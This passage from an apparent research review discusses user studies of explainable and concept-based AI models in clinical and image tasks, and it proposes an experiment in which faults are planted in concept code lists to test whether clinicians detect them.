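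That experiment repeated an older one on adjustable predictions and contained no planted errors like the three-bathroom apartment. Evidence from other tasks suggests instead that explanations help people spot mistakes. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), non-experts looking for defects overruled 79.1% of the model's wrong predictions with explanations and 65.8% without them.

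The email and apartment results may differ because people saw different kinds of information. A concept's value describes a single case, so a person can compare "time pressure" with the text of the email, whereas a weight applies to all cases. In the apartment experiments, the number of bathrooms was always correct, so the display contained no factual mistake to find. If this explanation is right, a two-layer model should show a patient's concept values first, next to the evidence for them, and the weights later.

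### How many concepts people will read

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, gave 125 people photographs of places and asked them to mark which concepts on a list, such as "bed" or "sofa", were present. A program used their answers to calculate scores for four possible scenes, and they then guessed which scene the model had predicted. Different groups saw 8, 16 or 32 concepts:

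| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the concepts present that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% |
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 seconds | 27.5 seconds | 46.2 seconds |
| Time per concept | 2.2 seconds | 1.7 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| Scene with the highest score was the model's prediction | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% |

People spent longer on longer lists of concepts but gave each concept less attention and missed more of them. The concepts added little to their understanding of the model. Another group saw only ten example pictures for each scene and guessed the model's prediction correctly 60.0% of the time, in 11.6 seconds per photograph.

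When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked people to weigh simplicity against how often an explanation matched the model, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% preferred 64. The researchers therefore recommend no more than 32, but this limit is based on stated preferences. People's performance had already declined well below 32 concepts, which is a reason to prefer something closer to eight. Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts based on this study.

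Lage and Doshi-Velez's psychiatric model has only four concepts, but the lists behind them contain more than 110 entries, about 70 of them for female gender. The limit of 32 concepts doesn't apply directly to these lists, because a reviewer reads each list once, not for every patient, and judges entries by name without searching a photograph. But if people skim long lists of concepts, they may also skim long lists of codes, and could easily miss a faulty entry among 70.

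### Expert users

The study closest to a clinical points system involved 87 optometrists. Gomez, Breininger and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short*, asked them how urgently patients should see a glaucoma specialist. One of the models was a logistic regression in the form of a scorecard. A patient starts with 470 points and loses or gains points for each test result. In one example, the sum is

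470 − 9 − 55 − 19 − 28 − 17 = 342

which is below 395 and therefore means an urgent referral. The optometrists judged some cases with this scorecard, some with the bare advice of a neural network, some with that advice and its three most important features, and some alone:

| Support | Correct referrals | Agreement with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | – |
| Advice only | 58% | 77% |
| Advice with three important features | 60% | 92% |
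| Scorecard | 62% | 85% |

The advice was right for 80% of the cases in every version, so the optometrists would have done better by always following it. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three kinds of support. All the optometrists began with the unsupported cases, so practice may account for part of the improvement over 51%.

There was no sign that the scorecard helped the optometrists spot errors. They accepted wrong advice slightly more often with the scorecard than with the advice alone, though this difference was not significant. Naming the three important features made them significantly more likely to accept wrong advice. These results come from one wrong case per person for each kind of support, and the optometrists spent only about half a minute on each patient. Still, 54% of them preferred the scorecard, so preference is a poor guide to whether a format helps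 people find mistakes.

In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts did benefit from transparency when marking brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Their F1 score, which combines the share of real awakenings they found with the share of their marks that were correct, was on average 18% higher with transparent assistance than with opaque assistance, and about 30% higher when they used the assistance for quality control. The advantage was not significant when the researchers looked only at the number of awakenings. Sleep scoring may suit explanations better than glaucoma referrals, since an expert can see in the recording whether an awakening is there, but nobody can tell from an optometrist's test results whether the patient will need surgery.

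### A test of the association lists

None of these experiments tests the distinctive part of Lage and Doshi-Velez's design. In Bogani and colleagues' models, a neural network detected the concepts, so there were no lists to check. People could not simulate the model either, because they did not see its weights and saw only whether each concept was on or off, while the model used finer values. The apartment and glaucoma studies had readable sums but no concept layer. Lage and Doshi-Velez's own experiments used simulated users who never made mistakes.

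A table approved by an expert still needs to be tested. In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026), one radiologist drew up the table that links 11 concepts to six diagnostic labels, and a formal evaluation by radiologists has not yet been done. Language models cannot replace human reviewers. *ConSim* (2025) uses them in place of people to measure how well concept explanations let someone predict a model's output, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can make these predictions without using the explanation. Tests with language models also can't show whether a clinician would have the patience to work through a list of 70 codes.

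A direct test would plant faults in the lists and ask clinicians to find them. The psychiatric table would be suitable, after a panel of other clinicians had cleaned it up and chart reviews had established which patients really have each concept. The researchers could then add several kinds of fault:

- a code that clearly doesn't belong, such as a disease of the neck joints under "female gender"
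- a related code that the panel rejected, such as "other insomnia" under "anxiety"
- a code with a suitable name that makes the concept less accurate, like lorazepam in the earlier example
- a list with most of its common codes missing, like the "mention of service" list that contained only "reservation"

Different clinicians should get different faults, so that one very easy or very hard code doesn't decide the result. Some lists should contain no faults, and nobody should know how many to expect. List length should vary too, to show whether people miss more in a list of 70 than in a list of 11.

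The study would need three groups, each given the same amount of time. One would see only the lists. Another would also see, for each code, how many patients have that code as their only evidence of the concept, with a few of their charts. The last would see no lists, only patients' records and the concept values the model gave them, as someone checking a neural network would. That group could not name a faulty code, so all three should also say which concepts they consider unreliable and what is wrong with them.

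A study should count the sound entries that reviewers delete as well as the faults they find, because a reviewer who deletes everything finds every wrong entry. Suppose a table has 110 entries, including 8 planted errors, and a clinician deletes 6 of the errors and 10 sound entries. The clinician has found 75% of the errors and removed about 10% of the sound entries, but 10 of the 16 deletions were mistakes. Whether the table is now better depends on how many patients each entry affects, so the researchers should recalculate the concept values and compare them with the chart reviews. Missing codes need a separate score because deleting entries can't restore them.

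Such a study could be small. Suppose clinicians recognise 70% of the faults with the lists and 50% without them. With eight faults per clinician and a correlation of 0.2 between answers from the same clinician, about 28 clinicians in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The clinicians could then judge the model's predictions for new patients, including some predictions that a planted fault had made wrong. This would show whether people who overlook a bad code in the list still notice its effect on a patient's prediction, or whether having approved the list makes them less likely to question the prediction.
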